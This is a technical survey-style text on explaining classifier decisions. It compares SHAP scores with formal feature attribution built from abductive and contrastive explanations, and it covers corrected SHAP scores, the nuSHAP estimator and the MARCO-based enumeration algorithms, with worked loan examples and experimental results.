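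Létoffé and colleagues count inputs instead of explanations. Their coverage score for a feature is the share of the feature space that matches at least one AXp containing that feature. For the applicant with all four assets, the score is 5/16 for *a*, 1/4 for *b*, and 1/8 for *c* and *d*. Replacing AXps with CXps changes the numbers but not the ranking in this example, though whether that always holds is an open question.

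*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proposes counting the inputs for which a feature is useful, meaning that the input's class depends on the feature's value. This count measures a feature's importance to the model as a whole rather than to one decision. In the original loan model, the decision depends on proof of income for 14 of the 16 possible applicants and on each of the other features for 2.

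LIME and SHAP give negative scores to features that weigh against the predicted class. FFA scores run only from 0 to 1, because an AXp contains just the feature values that together guarantee the decision and leaves out those that weigh against it. The original loan model approves seven of all sixteen possible applicants (44%), but only three of the eight without a long credit history (38%). The missing history therefore counted against this applicant, yet its FFA is 0, the same as for a feature that the model ignores.

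## Where SHAP scores and feature relevance disagree

If all sixteen possible loan applicants are equally likely, the exact SHAP scores are 91/192 for proof of income (*a*), 11/192 each for the guarantor (*b*) and the collateral (*c*), and −5/192 for the credit history (*d*). SHAP ranks the features in the same order as FFA but disagrees with it mildly, giving the missing credit history a nonzero score even though *d* occurs in no AXp. For some other models, SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above the relevant ones. Since 2023, Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé have argued from such cases that SHAP scores mislead people, and they have proposed a replacement.

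### The game behind SHAP

In a game whose players are features, a function $\nu$ assigns a number to every set of features. If $F$ is the set of all $m$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Sc}(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big(\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\big)$$

The difference in brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $m!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, so the sum averages this difference over all orders.

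The formula accepts any function $\nu$, and SHAP uses the expected output:

$$\nu_e(S) = \mathbf{E}\big[\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \mid x_j = v_j \text{ for all } j \in S\big]$$

For the loan, an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, so $\nu_e(S)$ is the approval rate among the matching applicants. In a quarter of all orders, the credit history comes first, and fixing its absence lowers the approval rate from 7/16 to 6/16. In a twelfth of all orders, it comes second, after the proof of income, and the rate falls from 7/8 to 6/8. In every other order, the guarantor or the collateral comes earlier, and the credit history makes no difference. The score of the credit history is the average change, −1/16 × 1/4 − 1/8 × 1/12 = −5/192.

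The four scores add up to 9/16, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 7/16. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) notes that, for every model, SHAP scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output, and warns that the scores have no causal meaning.

### A tree in which the decisive feature scores zero

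In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) use a regression tree (a decision tree that outputs a number instead of a class) with two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$. The instance to be explained is (1, 1), which has an output of 1. Fixing $x_1$ guarantees this output and fixing $x_2$ alone does not, so $\{x_1\}$ is the only AXp and also the only CXp.

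| Features fixed | Outputs of the matching inputs | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

Two features can be fixed in only two orders. If $x_1$ is fixed first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of 1/4. If it is fixed after $x_2$, it lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, a contribution of −1/4. These average to 0, so $x_1$ has a SHAP score of 0 even though it determines the output. Feature $x_2$ is irrelevant, but it contributes 1/2 when fixed first and 0 when fixed second, so its score is 1/4, the entire difference between the output and its expected value.

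*The Explanation Game* (2019) uses the fact that a Shapley score computed against a distribution of reference inputs is the average of the scores against each single reference. In each comparison, a feature that is not fixed takes the reference's value. Against (0, 0), $x_1$ scores 1/2 and $x_2$ scores 1. Against (0, 1), $x_1$ scores −1/2 and $x_2$ scores 0. Against the two inputs with $x_1 = 1$, both features score 0. So $x_1$ has a clear effect in both comparisons where its value differs from the instance's, upwards in one and downwards in the other, and its overall score is 0 only because the two effects cancel in the average.

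The score of $x_1$ is exactly zero only for particular output values. If the outputs for $x_1 = 0$ are $p$ when $x_2 = 1$ and $q$ when $x_2 = 0$, the scores are $(4 - 3p - q)/8$ for $x_1$ and $(p - q)/8$ for $x_2$. With $p = 3/2$, changing $q$ from −1/2 to −1/4 changes the score of $x_1$ from 0 to −1/32, but $x_2$ still has a much larger score, 7/32. The score of $x_2$ remains larger over a whole range of output values.

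With numerical outputs, relevance also depends on how far apart two outputs must be to count as different. Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a tolerance $\delta$, which they set to 0.5 for this tree. Taken literally, this makes 3/2 the same as 1, so fixing $x_2$ would also be sufficient and both features would be relevant. The example works only with a tolerance below 0.5. The three researchers' 2026 overview avoids the problem by requiring equal outputs.

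### The argument against SHAP scores

The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A SHAP score is supposed to measure a feature's influence on the prediction, so a feature without influence should score zero and a feature with influence should not.
2. A feature influences the prediction if and only if it is relevant.
3. For some models, exact SHAP scores are zero for relevant features and not zero for irrelevant ones.
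4. So SHAP scores can mislead people about influence, however accurately a tool computes them.

The premise about what SHAP should measure goes back to Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who proposed the expected-value game in 2010, before SHAP existed. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes their claim that a feature without influence gets a contribution of zero. It uses duality to justify the link between influence and relevance, since an irrelevant feature occurs in no AXp and no CXp and so is never needed to keep or change the prediction.

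*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature, one with no role in any explanation, can have a nonzero exact SHAP score and can outrank a relevant feature. It also proves that a relevant feature can score zero, even when an irrelevant one does not. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a decision tree with four features, where the only AXp is {1, 2}. The relevant features, 1 and 2, both have exact scores of 0, while the irrelevant features, 3 and 4, score −0.042 and −0.208.

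Some of these examples look contrived. One tree in the 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues has the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7, and its SHAP scores depend on averaging these labels as if they were quantities. If the labels are just names, the average of 17/12 is meaningless. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) set out to answer this objection, as well as the suspicions that the counterexamples are rare or need a model whose output jumps. They prove that there are arbitrarily many misleading cases among Boolean classifiers, whose features and class are all 0 or 1, so that the expected output is a probability.

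This disagreement can arise even in an ordinary classifier. Suppose a lender approves everyone without debts, and approves people with debts only if they have proof of income, a guarantor and collateral. An applicant has debts and all three of the other features. These three features form the only AXp. The applicant would be rejected if any one of them were missing, whereas clearing the debts would change nothing. If all sixteen possible applicants are equally likely, each of the three has a SHAP score of 15/64, while the debts, which are irrelevant, have the largest score in absolute terms, −17/64. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) base their argument on a decision tree in which three of four features likewise form the only AXp.

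For continuous models, Létoffé and colleagues construct functions that are Lipschitz continuous, which means that a fixed constant limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Researchers use this property to make models robust against adversarial examples. One such function takes two numbers between 0 and 2 and outputs $x_1$ plus a multiple of $x_1 - 1$, where the multiple depends on $x_2$. At $x_1 = 1$ the extra term is zero, so fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of $x_2$. For other values of $x_1$, $x_2$ can affect the output. At the instance (1, 1), the SHAP scores are 0 for $x_1$ and $\alpha$ for $x_2$, where $\alpha$ is a nonzero parameter that the function's designer can choose freely (a larger $\alpha$ also makes the function steeper). They also prove that misleading examples exist even among infinitely differentiable functions.

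### Two meanings of influence

Whether relevance is the right test of influence remains open to dispute. Under one of the Shapley value's axioms, a player that adds nothing to any set scores zero. *The Explanation Game* proves a corresponding result for features, which is that a feature scores zero if it never changes the output, whatever the input. The irrelevant features in the counterexamples do not meet this condition. In the regression tree, $x_2$ determines whether the output is 3/2 or −1/2 whenever $x_1 = 0$. The debts determine the outcome for seven of the eight possible combinations of assets.

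The argument uses "no influence" in two senses. In the axiom, it means no effect anywhere in the feature space, but in the link to relevance, it means no role in the AXps of one instance. The counterexamples are compatible with the axiom, but they refute the stronger reading that a score of zero means a feature plays no part in this decision. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's wording encourages that reading.

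SHAP scores describe how an average changes, whereas relevance concerns what guarantees a decision. For the lender that considers debts, 9/16 of all possible applicants get a loan, but only 1/8 of those with debts do. A large negative score for debts is therefore a sensible way to show what counted against this applicant. An AXp can't show this, because it includes only the features that secured the loan, which here are the three assets.

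A SHAP score of 0 for a relevant feature is also easy to explain, but it is harder to justify. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area alone, and the predicted price of one flat equals the average. Fixing the floor area doesn't change the expected output, so the area's SHAP score is 0. The score correctly reflects that there is no gap between this price and the average. But a feature importance chart that shows 0 for floor area will mislead almost anyone who reads it, since the predicted price depends only on the area.

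SHAP scores also depend on how common inputs are, whereas relevance is the same whether an input is common or rare, as long as it is possible. If only one input in a hundred has $x_1 = 0$ in the regression tree, and the features are independent, the score of $x_2$ falls from 1/4 to 1/200. The critics' examples assume that all inputs are equally likely, while users of SHAP normally estimate the averages from a dataset. This changes the numbers, but $x_1$ still scores 0, so the disagreement remains.

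Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik defend SHAP on its track record. In recent work quoted in the 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues, they acknowledge studies of SHAP's limitations but point to its demonstrated effectiveness and its part in discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The reply is fair, but the demand goes further than the evidence. A conclusion may be wrong if it relies on reading a SHAP score as a statement about what a decision depends on, but the counterexamples don't show how many conclusions do.

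Sarpong and Commey (2026) offer a better defence in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, although they are not responding to the critics. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Within Shapley methods, they say, the choice of $\nu$ often matters most. On this view, the critics have shown that $\nu_e$ is the wrong choice for one purpose. It also follows that anyone who publishes SHAP scores should state what the scores measure, and the survey ends with a checklist for doing so.

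### What the axioms allow

No scoring method can keep two of SHAP's main properties and also give every irrelevant feature a score of zero. The first property is that the scores add up to the output minus the average output. The second is linearity, which means that the scores for the difference between two models are the differences between their scores. Models with two features show this impossibility at the instance (1, 1), with all four inputs equally likely.

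- In the model that outputs $x_2$, the feature $x_1$ is irrelevant and must score 0. The output is 1 and the average is 1/2, so $x_2$ scores 1/2.
- The model $x_2 - x_1x_2$ outputs 0 whenever $x_1 = 1$. Its only AXp is $\{x_1\}$, so $x_2$ must score 0.
- The difference between these two models is $x_1x_2$. By linearity, $x_2$ must score 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 in it. The same argument with the features swapped gives $x_1$ a score of 1/2.
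- The scores for $x_1x_2$ then add up to 1. But its output is 1 and its average is 1/4, so they should add up to 3/4.

SHAP gives each feature of $x_1x_2$ a score of 3/8, which satisfies linearity and the sum requirement. As a result, $x_2$ gets a score of 1/8 in $x_2 - x_1x_2$, where it is irrelevant. Adjusting SHAP's scores can't fix this unless at least one of the requirements is dropped.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, report a similar difficulty with a common list of axioms. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output minus the output at some baseline input. Sensitivity requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output, the same condition as in *The Explanation Game*. They find that naive attempts to restate sensitivity for a single input lead to contradictions. Together with linearity, the ordinary versions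 of these axioms require the attribution for a smooth model to equal each feature's slope times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model can only cause small changes to the attribution, the remainder is small for nearly linear models.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore keep only linearity. They start with the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, choose the scores for these, and extend them to other models by addition. In one version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature alone has the instance's value. On the regression tree, this gives 1 for $x_1$ and 5/4 for $x_2$, so the irrelevant feature $x_2$ again scores higher. Giving up completeness and sensitivity does not make scores reflect relevance any better as long as they are averages of the output.

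### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva keep Shapley's formula and replace the game. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, they trace the misleading results to the expected-value function and propose several others. The main one depends only on sufficiency:

$$\nu_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is a sufficient set} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Shapley values of this game are the corrected SHAP scores. They correspond to the Shapley-Shubik voting index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954 to measure a member's power by the chance that the member is critical to a coalition's winning. Létoffé and colleagues attribute SHAP's failures to the fact that it does not account for whether a feature is critical to sufficiency.

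In every order of the features, exactly one feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, and that feature gets the whole point for that order. For the original loan, the set becomes sufficient once it contains the proof of income and either the guarantor or the collateral. In a third of the orders, the proof of income comes before both of the others, and whichever of those two comes first completes the set. In the other two thirds, the proof of income completes it. The corrected scores are therefore 2/3 for the proof of income, 1/6 each for the guarantor and the collateral, and 0 for the credit history, which never completes the set. In the regression tree, the scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and for the applicant with debts they are 1/3 for each asset and 0 for the debts.

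Létoffé and colleagues designed the score to satisfy three properties:

- Compliance with relevancy: a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.
- Value independence: renaming or changing the outputs leaves the scores alone, as long as the instance's output stays different from the outputs it differed from before.
- Numerical neutrality: the score makes sense for classes that are not numbers.

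The last two hold because $\nu_a$ depends only on whether an output matches the instance's. To prove compliance, suppose that adding feature $i$ makes a set sufficient. The enlarged set contains an AXp, which must include $i$, since otherwise the set would have been sufficient without it. An irrelevant feature therefore never contributes and scores 0. Conversely, if $i$ belongs to an AXp, adding it to the other members of that AXp raises $\nu_a$ by 1. Its other contributions can't be negative, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when it grows, so its score is positive.

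Corrected scores avoid the contradiction above because they are not linear and always add up to 1, whatever the average output. However, they lose some information that SHAP provides. No corrected score is negative, so the debts and the missing credit history both get 0, just as they do under FFA. These zeros are right if a score should measure a feature's part in guaranteeing the decision. That premise is in dispute, so compliance with relevancy is not independent evidence that corrected scores are better.

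Létoffé and colleagues also describe a more modest repair, which keeps the averaging but replaces the model's output with 1 if it equals the instance's output and with 0 otherwise. This fixes the scores in the regression tree, where $x_1$ now gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0. They ran the SHAP tool with this change on six small decision trees with a total of 112 possible instances. The ordinary tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, by absolute score, in 43 instances, and the modified tool did so in none. For an approved loan, however, the replacement changes nothing, because the output is already 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The credit history's score stays at −5/192, and the debts still rank first for the other lender.

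Corrected scores are harder to compute than exact SHAP scores. For deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits, a restricted kind of logical circuit, exact SHAP scores take polynomial time because the circuit's expected output is easy to calculate. Létoffé and colleagues prove that corrected scores are NP-hard for the same circuits, because they can be used to determine whether a feature is relevant. If the model is given as a complete table of inputs and outputs, corrected scores take time polynomial in the size of the table, which grows exponentially with the number of features.

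### How nuSHAP estimates the scores

Because exact corrected scores are out of reach for most models, Marques-Silva and colleagues built nuSHAP, a prototype that estimates them. It uses an algorithm that Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published in 2009 for Shapley values in general:

1. Choose an error $\epsilon$ and a probability $\alpha$ of exceeding it, and work out how many orders $r$ are necessary.
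2. Draw an order of the features at random, with all orders equally likely.
3. Go through the order. For each feature, check whether the features before it are sufficient and whether they are sufficient together with it. If only the second is true, add 1 to the feature's count.
4. After $r$ orders, divide every count by $r$.

If the random order for the loan is *d*, *b*, *a*, *c*, the sets to check are {d}, {d, b} and {d, b, a}. The first sufficient set is {d, b, a}, so *a*, the proof of income, gets the point. Each estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the exact score with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$. If the sufficiency checks are exact, an irrelevant feature gets an estimate of exactly 0 in every run, however short, because it is never critical. A relevant feature that is rarely critical can also get an estimate of 0, if it isn't critical in any of the sampled orders.

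In their experiments comparing nuSHAP with SHAP, Marques-Silva and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.0015 and $\alpha$ to 0.015. For a feature whose true score is 1/2, the hardest case, this requires about 660,000 orders by the normal approximation. With many features, each order can take many checks, so a solver that needs even a hundredth of a second per check would be far too slow.

nuSHAP therefore does not query a solver in these experiments. It checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs and their predicted classes: a set passes if every row with a different class differs from the instance in at least one of the fixed features. The time for one check grows with the number of rows times the number of features. The scores are then corrected SHAP scores of the sample, and a feature that is irrelevant in the model can score well above zero. If the only declined applicant in the sample has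 every asset except proof of income, either the proof of income or the missing credit history is enough to tell the successful applicant apart, and each gets a score of 1/2.

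## Computing and approximating formal feature attribution

Exact FFA requires every AXp of a decision. One pass over the features finds a single AXp, and repeating the pass in the same order finds the same one. Yu and colleagues therefore compute FFA with a version of MARCO, an algorithm for listing all minimal contradictory parts of a set of constraints. It uses the duality between AXps and CXps to steer the search towards explanations that are still missing. MARCO is an anytime algorithm, which means a user can stop it at any point and estimate the scores from the AXps found so far.

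### How the enumeration works

The algorithm starts with an empty list of AXps and an empty list of CXps, and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a candidate *Y*, which is a minimal hitting set of the known AXps and not yet in the list of CXps. If there is none, stop.
2. Ask the solver whether changing the features in *Y*, with all others fixed, can change the class.
3. If it can, add *Y* to the list of CXps.
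4. If it cannot, the features outside *Y* form a sufficient set. Shrink this set to an AXp with the usual pass and add it to the list of AXps.

For the original loan, with proof of income (*a*), a guarantor (*b*), collateral (*c*) and no long credit history (*d*), the search goes as follows:

| Round | Candidate | Can changing it cost the applicant the loan? | New explanation | Solver calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
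| 1 | {} | no | AXp {a, c}, from {a, b, c, d} | 1 + 4 |
| 2 | {a} | yes | CXp {a} | 1 |
| 3 | {c} | no | AXp {a, b}, from {a, b, d} | 1 + 3 |
| 4 | {b, c} | yes | CXp {b, c} | 1 |

In the fifth round, the only minimal hitting sets of the two AXps are {a} and {b, c}. Both are already in the list of CXps, so the search stops after eleven solver calls, compared with four for finding a single AXp.

Step 4 always finds a new AXp, because the candidate *Y* shares a feature with every known AXp, so none of them lies entirely outside *Y*. Step 3 doesn't need to shrink *Y*, because any smaller set inside it would miss at least one known AXp and so could not change the class. Each round with a candidate therefore adds one explanation, and the total number of rounds is the number of AXps and CXps combined, plus a last round without a candidate.

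After the first round, {a, c} is the only known AXp, so the estimated FFA is 1 for *a* (proof of income) and *c* (collateral) and 0 for *b* and *d*. The exact scores for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the error, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, is 1.0. Finding the AXp {a, b} in the third round reduces the error to 0, but the proof that no AXp is missing comes only in the fifth round.

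Even if a run is unfinished, a feature in at least one known AXp or CXp must have an exact FFA above 0, and a feature missing from at least one known AXp must have an exact FFA below 1. A feature that forms a CXp by itself has an FFA of exactly 1, and the proof of income is found to be such a feature in the second round. An estimate of 0 does not prove that the exact FFA is 0. After the first round, the guarantor and the credit history both have an estimate of 0, but only the credit history has an exact FFA of 0.

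### Why the search aims at CXps

The algorithm also works with the roles of AXps and CXps exchanged. It then searches for AXps by proposing minimal hitting sets of the known CXps, testing whether they are sufficient, and extracting a CXp whenever a candidate fails. Although FFA counts AXps, searching for CXps usually produces AXps sooner. Early candidates usually fail because too few explanations have been found to propose the right features, and every failure produces an explanation of the opposite kind. A search for CXps therefore collects many AXps before it finds its first few CXps. In the loan example, a search for AXps can fail with {} and {b} and collect both CXps before it finds its first AXp in the third round, while the search for CXps finds an AXp in the first round.

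Searching for CXps also makes the AXps found along the way more varied. If all known AXps share a feature, that feature alone can be a candidate CXp, and if it turns out not to be a CXp, the next AXp cannot contain it. When searching for AXps instead, successive candidates tend to be similar because the hitting-set solver reuses earlier work to find each one.

### Why the first AXps are not a random sample

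Which AXps are found early depends on the order of the candidates and the order in which each pass tries to drop features. In the loan example, an alphabetical pass always finds {a, c} first. Stopping after one AXp therefore overrates the collateral and underrates the guarantor in every run, so averaging over repeated runs does not help.

This bias can persist for many rounds. For example, the decision whose CXps are ten separate pairs of features has 1,024 AXps, and each of the twenty features has an FFA of 1/2. If the pass always tries to drop the first feature of a pair before the second, the first AXp consists of the second feature from each pair. The search can then propose these ten features one at a time, and each failure leads to an AXp that differs from the first in only one pair. After eleven AXps, the estimates are 10/11 for the second features and 1/11 for the first features.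 The error has fallen only from 10 to 8.2, whereas estimates from eleven randomly chosen AXps would have an average error of about 2.5.

Shuffling the order of each pass would help in this example, but it would not make all AXps equally likely. In the earlier lender example, the applicant has the AXps {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. A pass in random order ends with {age, purpose} only if it tries to drop the credit score and the bank balance before the other two features, which happens in 1/6 of all orders. It ends with each of the other two AXps in 5/12 of orders. Counting the results of many such passes would give age a score of 1/6 and the credit score 5/12, although the FFA of both is 1/3. nuSHAP can bound its error because it draws feature orders uniformly at random, but MARCO does not draw AXps uniformly, so the usual error bounds for random samples do not apply to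 it.

### Tests on images in 2023

Yu and colleagues tested the search on boosted trees, with 25 trees of depth 3 per class. For eleven tabular datasets with up to 15 features, they could list all AXps and compute exact scores. For two logistic regression models that predict which software changes will introduce defects, exact FFA took less than a second per instance because these models are monotone. FFA and weighted FFA were almost identical after normalization in these experiments.

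Exact scores were harder to compute for images, and became feasible only after the researchers shrank the images from 28×28 to 10×10 pixels. They used two tasks with handwritten digits from MNIST, telling 1 from 3 and 1 from 7, and one with chest X-rays, telling pneumonia from normal cases. They explained fifteen images per task. The table shows the average error, summed over all pixels, after different running times.

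| Images | Reference | 10 s | 120 s | 600 s | 1,200 s | 3,600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10, 1 vs 3 | exact FFA | 5.74 | 4.62 | 3.37 | 2.67 | – |
| 10×10, 1 vs 7 | exact FFA | 4.16 | 2.50 | 1.42 | 1.01 | – |
| 10×10, X-rays | exact FFA | 5.37 | 3.39 | 2.22 | 1.64 | – |
| 28×28, 1 vs 3 | estimate after 2 hours | 9.44 | 6.81 | 4.51 | 3.13 | 2.69 |
| 28×28, 1 vs 7 | estimate after 2 hours | 11.78 | 6.94 | 4.51 | 3.30 | 2.18 |
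| 28×28, X-rays | estimate after 2 hours | 8.17 | 5.69 | 4.89 | 3.77 | 3.10 |

For the small 1-vs-3 images, the error per pixel averaged 0.057 after ten seconds and 0.027 after twenty minutes. The pixel ranking also improved, with Kendall's tau rising from 0.49 to 0.80 (1 means two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other). This may be accurate enough to show which parts of a digit matter, but many pairs of pixels are still in the wrong order.

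The average error fell with each longer time limit, but slowly. If AXps had arrived at a steady rate as a random sample, a run 120 times as long would have cut the error to about one eleventh. The error for the 1-vs-3 images fell only to just under half.

The results for the large images are weaker evidence, because the reference is the same search's estimate after two hours. The difference must therefore reach zero at two hours, even if the estimate is far from the exact scores. The search had not settled after one hour. Between the first hour and the second, the 1-vs-3 estimates changed by 2.69 in total, about as much as the remaining error on the small images.

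Given enough time, the search lists every AXp and so reaches the exact scores. Yu and colleagues say that their estimates converge quickly in the experiments but leave open whether they do so in general. The example with ten pairs suggests that they do not, at least if every pass uses the same order.

### Why listing the CXps is not a shortcut

The CXps of a decision determine its AXps, and a solver can list CXps directly. Some decisions have far fewer CXps than AXps. However, in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2024), Yu, Farr and colleagues showed that calculating FFA from a list of CXps is #P-hard, even if every CXp has only two features. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula, and researchers consider #P-hardness stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

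Calculating FFA exactly is hard even when every CXp has two features. Take a decision with such CXps, and let *N* be the unknown number of its AXps. Add a feature *u* that forms a new CXp with each of the existing features. An AXp must now contain either *u* or all the other features. Exactly one AXp leaves *u* out, and each of the others consists of *u* and one of the original AXps. The FFA of *u* is therefore *N*/(*N* + 1), so calculating it also gives *N*. Finding *N* amounts to counting the minimal vertex covers of a graph, which is #P-complete.

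(The published proof uses a more complicated construction and misses some AXps. For three features with the CXps {1, 2} and {2, 3}, its formula can give four AXps, although there are only two, {2} and {1, 3}. The shorter argument shows that the theorem still holds.)

### Switching from CXps to AXps during the search

A search for CXps gives good estimates early but can take a long time to finish. For each AXp it finds, it makes one solver call for every feature outside the candidate. If the CXps are small, the candidates are too, so more calls are needed. A search for AXps confirms each AXp with a single call and instead goes through the features one by one to extract CXps. When CXps are small, most of these calls only have to find an input with a different class, which is usually faster than proving that none exists.

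Yu and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called MARCO-S. It starts with CXps as the target and switches to AXps when either of these conditions holds:

$$\frac{\sum_{X \in \mathbb{A}^w} |X|}{\sum_{Y \in \mathbb{C}^w} |Y|} \ge \alpha \qquad \text{or} \qquad \left|\, |Y_{\text{new}}| - \frac{1}{w}\sum_{Y \in \mathbb{C}^w} |Y| \,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathbb{A}^w$ and $\mathbb{C}^w$ are the last $w$ AXps and CXps, and $Y_{\text{new}}$ is the latest CXp. The experiments used $w = 50$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, so the search switches if recent AXps are on average at least twice as large as recent CXps, or if the size of the newest CXp is within one feature of the recent average. The second condition should indicate that the known AXps are varied enough for CXp sizes to have settled. But it checks only one new CXp, whose size can be close to the average by chance.

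The switch changes only the kind of hitting set the solver looks for. No work is lost, because the solver keeps both lists and everything it has learned. The method could switch back later, but the implementation switches only once because a search for AXps normally finishes much earlier.

The tests covered 75 instances from five datasets: the three image tasks at 10×10 pixels, news headlines labelled as sarcastic or not, and tweets that may or may not report a real disaster. The models were boosted trees, with 25 to 40 trees per class. The table shows the average number of explanations and the average time until the scores were exact.

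| Dataset | AXps | CXps | Aim at AXps | Aim at CXps | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 vs 3 | 15,781 | 17,158 | 9,351 s | 14,787 s | 9,971 s |
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | 4,028 | 3,559 | 2,844 s | 7,412 s | 2,959 s |
| X-rays | 8,803 | 6,149 | 1,972 s | 8,344 s | 2,016 s |
| Sarcasm | 12,542 | 488 | 670 s | 33,391 s | 975 s |
| Disaster | 22,853 | 4,792 | 1,439 s | 32,625 s | 1,626 s |

The choice of target matters most when a decision has many more AXps than CXps. For the sarcastic headlines, targeting CXps took fifty times as long as targeting AXps. The number of rounds is the same either way, so the difference must come from how long each round takes. Across all five datasets, MARCO-S took 8% longer than a search that targeted AXps from the start, and less than a fifth as long as one that targeted CXps throughout.

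The early estimates are usually better with the extra 8%. On average over all instances, the search for CXps had the smaller error for about the first 2% of the longest running time, and the search for AXps was more accurate after that. MARCO-S, which switched after 107 seconds on average, stayed close to whichever was better. It beat both alternatives for almost the entire run on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the estimated scores with the exact ones as probability distributions.

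Averaged over all datasets, the search for AXps found more AXps throughout, but its early estimates were worse. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity among the AXps. That is plausible, but they infer it from the quality of the estimates and do not report a separate measure of diversity.

The advantage of starting with CXps also depends on the data. For the sarcastic headlines, targeting AXps gave the better ranking from the beginning, so starting with CXps, as MARCO-S does, was a disadvantage. The early gain from CXps was clearest for the two tasks involving digits.

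Every AXp that MARCO-S lists is correct, even if the run stops early, and a finished run gives exact FFA scores. However, its switching conditions are rules of thumb, and Yu and colleagues prove no bound on the error in scores calculated before the run finishes.

### A shorter explanation with a bounded error

Another way to save time is to look for one short set of features that is almost sufficient, instead of counting AXps. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, define such a set by a threshold *T*. Among all inputs that have the instance's values for these features, at least a fraction *T* must have the same class as the instance, and removing any single feature must bring that fraction below *T*. The set is only locally minimal, since removing several features together might still keep the fraction at or above *T*.

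Their algorithm starts with all features, or with an AXp, and makes one pass. For each feature, it estimates the share without that feature and drops it if the estimate is still at least *T*. One way to estimate the share is to run the model on random inputs. To keep the error of one estimate within $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, the number of inputs must be at least

$$N \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

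The algorithm divides $\delta$ by the number of features, so that the probability of any estimate being too far off stays below $\delta$. With twenty features and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this takes 1,337 random inputs per feature. The final set then preserves the class for a share of at least $T - \epsilon$ of the matching inputs, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The other method, approximate model counting, is slower but more precise, and estimates the number of solutions of a formula to within a chosen factor.

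A single pass does not always reach a locally minimal set, as the loan example shows for a threshold of 80%. A pass in alphabetical order keeps *a* and drops *b*. It then keeps *c*, because {a, d} does not meet the threshold, and drops *d*. The result is {a, c}, but *c* could now be dropped too, because {a} alone meets the threshold. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would solve this.

With *T* at 95%, the sets for random forests were often much shorter than AXps. On the "ionosphere" dataset, which has 34 features, the average length fell from 21.5 features to 2.9, and on German credit data it fell from 12.3 to 3.2. On a parity problem, where almost every feature matters, it only fell from 6.8 to 6.4. Each explanation took between 0.13 and 6.6 seconds on average. On decision trees, where an exact method can find the shortest almost-sufficient sets, the two methods' average lengths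 differed by at most 0.2 features.

Izza and colleagues also tested binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1, on pairs of handwritten digits. With *T* at 99%, AXps of about 19 to 30 pixels shrank to between 9 and 13. An AXp took about half a second to compute, but shortening it by approximate counting took between 28 and 345 seconds on average, and for the digits 0 and 8, 11 out of 100 runs timed out.

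Computing these sets takes less work than computing exact FFA when sampling is enough, and they have a known error bound, unlike an unfinished FFA estimate. But the bound applies to the share of inputs that keep their class, not to the FFA of any feature. In the loan example, the set {a} correctly shows that proof of income is almost enough, but not that the guarantor and the collateral are interchangeable or that both matter more than the credit history.

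### From small models to neural networks

Exact solvers cannot compute even one AXp for large neural networks. The computation checks features with sequential solver calls, and the order in which it checks them affects both the length of the explanation and the running time. Choosing a good order requires some idea of which features matter, which is what the explanation is meant to show.

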